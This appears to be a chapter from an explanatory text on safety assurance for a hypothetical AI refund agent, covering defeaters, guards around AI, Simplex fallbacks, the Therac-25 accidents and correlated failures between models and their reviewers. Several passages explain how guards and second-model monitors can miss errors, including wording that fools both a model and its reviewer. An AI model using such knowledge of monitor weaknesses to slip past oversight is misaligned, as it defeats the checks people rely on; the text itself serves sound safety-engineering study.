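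A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) separates three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim may be false, for example that a clerk can also issue refunds from the payment company's website. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that the simulated customers were more honest than real ones. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, a proof that each returned item has only one claim record does not show that the item has only one payment, because the payment service might lose its idempotency keys.

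Engineers who want a system approved tend to look for evidence in its favor, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method Bloomfield and Rushby use, calls for a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons the assurance case might be wrong. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case made with this method is incomplete until its developers have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

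### Guarding the AI or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways to argue that a system containing AI is safe. In the dependability view, engineers place little or no reliance on the AI behaving well and rely instead on simpler components around it that they understand. In the trustworthiness view, developers seek assurance of the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Real systems can mix the two, but Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability view.

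Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can then override the AI. The safety claim depends on those two systems, so it holds however badly the AI flies. The commit guard on refunds works the same way.

The best argument for the trustworthiness view is that a guard can enforce only what it can observe. A self-driving car's guard has to locate pedestrians, and conventional software does this too crudely. It can brake for an obstacle ahead, but often late and sometimes needlessly. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such guards may need AI of their own, which brings back the original problem. In 2018 an Uber test car detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software kept reclassifying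 her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's plans against the same faulty perception would have offered little protection. The refund agent's guard has a similar limit, because no database rule can judge a customer's explanation.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a compromise used in nuclear power. A plant has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system. The safety case relies on the shutdown system alone. The other two are there to make shutdowns rare, since each one is expensive. The shop could likewise have a second model review refund requests, but calculate its maximum loss without relying on that review. The maximum would depend on a spending limit that neither model can change.

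Nobody understands a language model's inner workings well enough to rule out a rare failure, and a better average score does not change that. This is a stronger reason for Bloomfield and Rushby's pessimism than their view that a model's output has no connection to how the world works. That view is hard to reconcile with agents that find and prove inductive invariants, as some did in TLAPS-Bench.

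### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex pattern puts the dependability view into practice. A complex controller normally runs the system, but if a monitor detects danger, a switch gives control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the complex controller's authority without having to verify that controller. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a variant, Black-Box Simplex, that works even when engineers cannot see inside the complex controller, as is usual with a rented language model.

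The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. An aircraft, for example, must turn while it still has room to avoid crossing a boundary. For an agent, *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a safe halt, in which the software takes no action, explains the problem and calls a person. This works well if the agent has not yet changed anything. Stopping halfway through a task can cause harm, and the right fallback depends on what the agent has already done.

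| Where the refund agent stops | What a halt leaves behind | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Before claiming the item | Nothing | Give the request to a clerk |
| After the claim, before the payment request | A claim that blocks everyone else | Release the claim, or have a clerk finish the refund |
| After the request, with no reply | A payment that may or may not have happened | Keep the claim and reconcile it using the key |
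| After the payment, before saving the result | A refund that looks unfinished | Save the result and email the customer |

Ordinary code can carry out all four fallbacks, as long as it works from the ledger rather than the agent's prompt. Before each call, the runtime should check that a fallback would still exist afterwards. If none would, it should refuse the call or require approval. The volume deletion at PocketOS would have failed that check.

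Other tasks are harder. If the runtime stops a repair agent after it has restored one of three services, the cluster is left with a mix of old and new images. Either continuing or going back may be safer, and only engineers who know the services can decide which in advance. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such safety methods to language-driven controllers an open question.

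A fallback must also avoid inheriting the fault. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's backup server took over an alarm process that had already stalled, and the process stayed stalled. Handing a failing agent's prompt to a second model carries the same risk, because the prompt can contain out-of-date information, such as "not refunded" after a refund has been issued.

### The race condition in the Therac-25

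The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the race condition behind two of the overdoses, both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

The machine could deliver X-rays or electrons, which needed different settings. One software task read the operator's choice and then spent about eight seconds setting the magnets. Another task moved the turntable that shaped the beam. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, corrected it to "e" for electron and started the treatment. When an operator made this correction quickly enough, the first task missed it and the second acted on it, so the machine combined X-ray settings with the turntable position for electrons. The patient was prescribed 180 rads but, according to later simulations,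 received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. On 11 April the same fault caused another patient's overdose, and he died within three weeks.

The centre had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before the first of these accidents. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, tested it for a day afterwards and could not reproduce the error. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will by editing the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would.

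The same fault was present in an earlier machine, the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew as often as three times a week when new students were practising on one. He eventually traced them to this fault. Nobody had suffered an overdose, because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. For the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software instead of such circuits.

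The Therac-20's safe record was therefore evidence about the software and the protective circuits together, and it no longer applied when AECL reused the code without the circuits. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, warns that engineers still assume that software is safe in a new system because it was safe in an old one. The shop would make this mistake if it removed the commit guard as unnecessary because a year had passed without double refunds. Before removing the guard, it should count how many duplicates the guard had blocked.

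### When layers fail together

Suppose that one in 100 of the agent's proposals is unsafe, and that a guard missed one in 1,000 of the unsafe proposals in its tests. Multiplying the two gives one harmful payment in 100,000. But the correct calculation is

P(harm) = P(unsafe) × P(miss, given unsafe),

and the second factor must describe the proposals that this agent actually gets wrong. The test figure applies only if the causes of the agent's errors do not also make the guard more likely to miss them.

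Let *c* be the share of unsafe proposals that have a cause which also defeats the guard, such as a cleverly worded message that both a model and its reviewer believe. If the guard misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, then

P(harm) = 0.01 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.001).

With *c* at 5%, the shop would make about one harmful payment per 2,000 proposals. At a thousand proposals a day, that is one every two days, compared with one every hundred days under the simple multiplication. Making the guard perfect on all the other proposals would barely reduce that rate.

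Butler and Finelli raised this problem for systems in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and do so independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the true joint rate is once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would believe their system to be hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

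John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected under independence, and many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

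The choice of model affects how much voting helps. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. The figure was below 30% when one model wrote all the programs in a group.

Models that check decisions have the same weakness. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports on two agents that assessed the same 82,332 cases. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent, and 90.6% of the dangerous underestimates occurred when they agreed. A shop that called a clerk only when two models disagreed could miss most of the serious errors. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)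 found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

The shop could try to measure the second factor directly. By the rule of three, the guard would have to catch all of 3,000 unsafe proposals from the agent itself to show that it misses at most one in 1,000. Collecting that many proposals would take about 300,000 runs, the same number needed to test the whole system for one harm in 100,000. So although the guard makes the system safer, it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to test the claim.

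Design can give better grounds than testing for assuming independence. The database command that claims an item never reads the customer's message, so no wording can change how it works. Some shared causes of failure remain, such as the agent passing the guard a wrong item number. Engineers can list and examine these, but they cannot do that for the causes shared by two language models trained on much the same text.

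### Layers that check different things

The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes a different kind of layering. Each layer performs a different check as soon as the necessary information is available. The first compares the agent's plan with the user's intentions and the rules, before looking at the outside world. The second checks whether the agent has permission to act under current conditions. The third monitors the action itself. Each layer's guarantee holds with a stated probability and becomes the next layer's assumption.

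The system is safe only if all three guarantees hold, so the chances of failure add up. If the layers hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

P(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

If a system depends on three layers that each hold 99.9% of the time, all three hold at least 99.7% of the time, whether or not their failures are independent. If one weakness in a model made all three layers fail on the same runs, the system would fail less often than this bound allows. When a guard backs up an agent, however, the system fails only if both fail, so multiplying their failure rates gives too optimistic an estimate if they tend to fail together.

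The proposal is a good way to organise an argument, but it is still a sketch. Its example, a robot that visits care-home residents, uses illustrative numbers. Nobody yet has a sound way to estimate the probabilities, because each step of a run depends on the steps before it. The design also covers only single agents, so it doesn't address faults such as two copies of an agent each paying the same refund.

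### An assurance case for the refund agent

The shop's top claim needs to state a limit and the use it covers, such as "Of the refunds of up to $50 that the agent pays, at most 1 in 1,000 is a duplicate or unauthorised." At 1,000 refunds a day, that allows an average loss of $50 a day.

| Subclaim | Evidence able to support it | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop pays once per returned item, in any order of events | Proof of the claim rule, and forced races on the real database | Refunds that clerks issue on the payment company's website |
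| 2. A lost reply never leads to a second payment | Fault injection with late and repeated requests | How long the payment service will keep its keys |
| 3. The right customer gets the right amount | A fixed check against the order, with tests of every condition | Mistakes in the order record itself |
| 4. The agent has no other way to pay | Review of every tool and credential it can reach | Credentials that nobody knows about |
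| 5. The customer is entitled to the refund | Many runs on real requests, judged by experienced clerks | New kinds of deception, and cases where clerks disagree |
| 6. The list of hazards is complete | Hazard analysis, outside critics and incident reports | Completeness, which no evidence can establish |

The kinds of evidence are not interchangeable. Clean runs of a single agent provide little evidence about the first subclaim, and no proof can establish the fifth.

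One broken subclaim is enough to cause a wrong refund, so the failure rates add, as in the three-layer design. If the engineers allow a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the first four subclaims together, 9 in 10,000 remain for the model's judgement. By the rule of three, showing that the model meets this limit takes about 3,300 test refunds without an error. With a single error, it would take about 5,300.

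The allowance of 1 in 10,000 is the engineers' opinion, and Leveson would object to it. She argues that nobody can assess specific software flaws probabilistically, and that people trust a calculated number over experience. For example, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that changes to its Therac-25 had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", which is partly why staff there did not believe the machine had overdosed a patient.

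Leveson prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bans probabilities and accepts only facts that someone can verify. By 2017 the Navy had gone 54 years without losing a submarine in the programme, whereas before the programme it lost one every three years on average. We can't tell from that record how much the ban on probabilities contributed. Probabilities also suit the fifth subclaim better than submarines, because the agent repeats a short task thousands of times and clerks can count its errors. For the first four subclaims, the shop should follow Leveson and record what its engineers have verified, marking the allowance as a residual doubt.

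### Which evidence lapses after a change

The finished case describes one version of the system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI developers for treating a safety case mainly as a justification for release. In their account, many cases for advanced AI argue that a model is safe because its developer found no problem at the end of development. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and testing is only one step. Safety engineers expect a case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. A case that doesn't do this can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

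They also find technical errors. For example, a claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is linked directly to evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. They mainly criticise cases about catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and they acknowledge that the tests behind those cases are rigorous. The criticism applies only partly to the shop, because a company that rents a model cannot document how its supplier trained it. But the shop controls the runtime, the tools and the permissions, and can keep that part of its case up to date.

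| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new prompt | Tests of judgement, and the measured miss rate of any guard | Proof of the claim rule, and tests of the payment tool |
| New or altered tool | Proofs and tests of that tool, the review of how the agent can pay, and tests of judgement if the model sees a new description | Tests of unchanged tools by themselves |
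| New payment supplier | Tests of keys, late requests and status queries | Tests of judgement, if the tool looks the same to the model |

When the model is replaced, the guard's miss rate no longer applies because the new model makes different mistakes, but the proof of the claim rule still holds because it does not depend on the model's choices. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the assumptions behind every defeater, including defeaters that engineers have dismissed, so that reviewers know which ones to reopen when circumstances change.

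If a clerk needs three minutes to judge each case, renewing the tests of judgement with 3,300 cases takes 165 hours, about a month's work. A shop that adopted every new model on release would have to either repeat that work each time or rely on out-of-date evidence.

A staged release can spread the cost and limit the harm. At first the agent only proposes refunds, and clerks decide. Next it pays one refund in 20 (50 a day), and clerks review each one. If the payment tool enforces limits of $50 per refund and 50 refunds a day, the agent can lose at most $2,500 a day at that stage, whatever the model does.

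Bloomfield and Rushby describe a faster method for conventional software. If engineers are already 95% confident that the software has no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. Without that prior confidence, the same record gives only an even chance of another *n*. Each period of safe operation can then justify a longer one. The shop could use this method for its payment tool. The shop has no comparable grounds for confidence in the model, so the model's share of refunds should grow only as fast as the clerks' reviews support.

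After release, the shop needs measurements that give warning before the top claim fails, which Bloomfield and Rushby call safety performance indicators. One for a self-driving car is how often it passes within a metre of a pedestrian. For the refund agent, the shop could track the duplicates that the commit guard refuses, the claims that stay open for more than an hour and the refunds that clerks would have rejected. A sudden rise in refused duplicates costs no money, just as the blown fuses in Chicago harmed no patient, but someone should find the cause.

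The shop also needs to learn about other companies' incidents. Airlines work under rules that require prompt reports and investigations. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. Hospitals with a Therac-25 had no such help. After the first accident in Tyler, the hospital's physicist asked AECL about other overdoses and, by his account, its staff said they knew of none. Leveson and Turner find this odd, because the company must have known about one in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the second overdose there.
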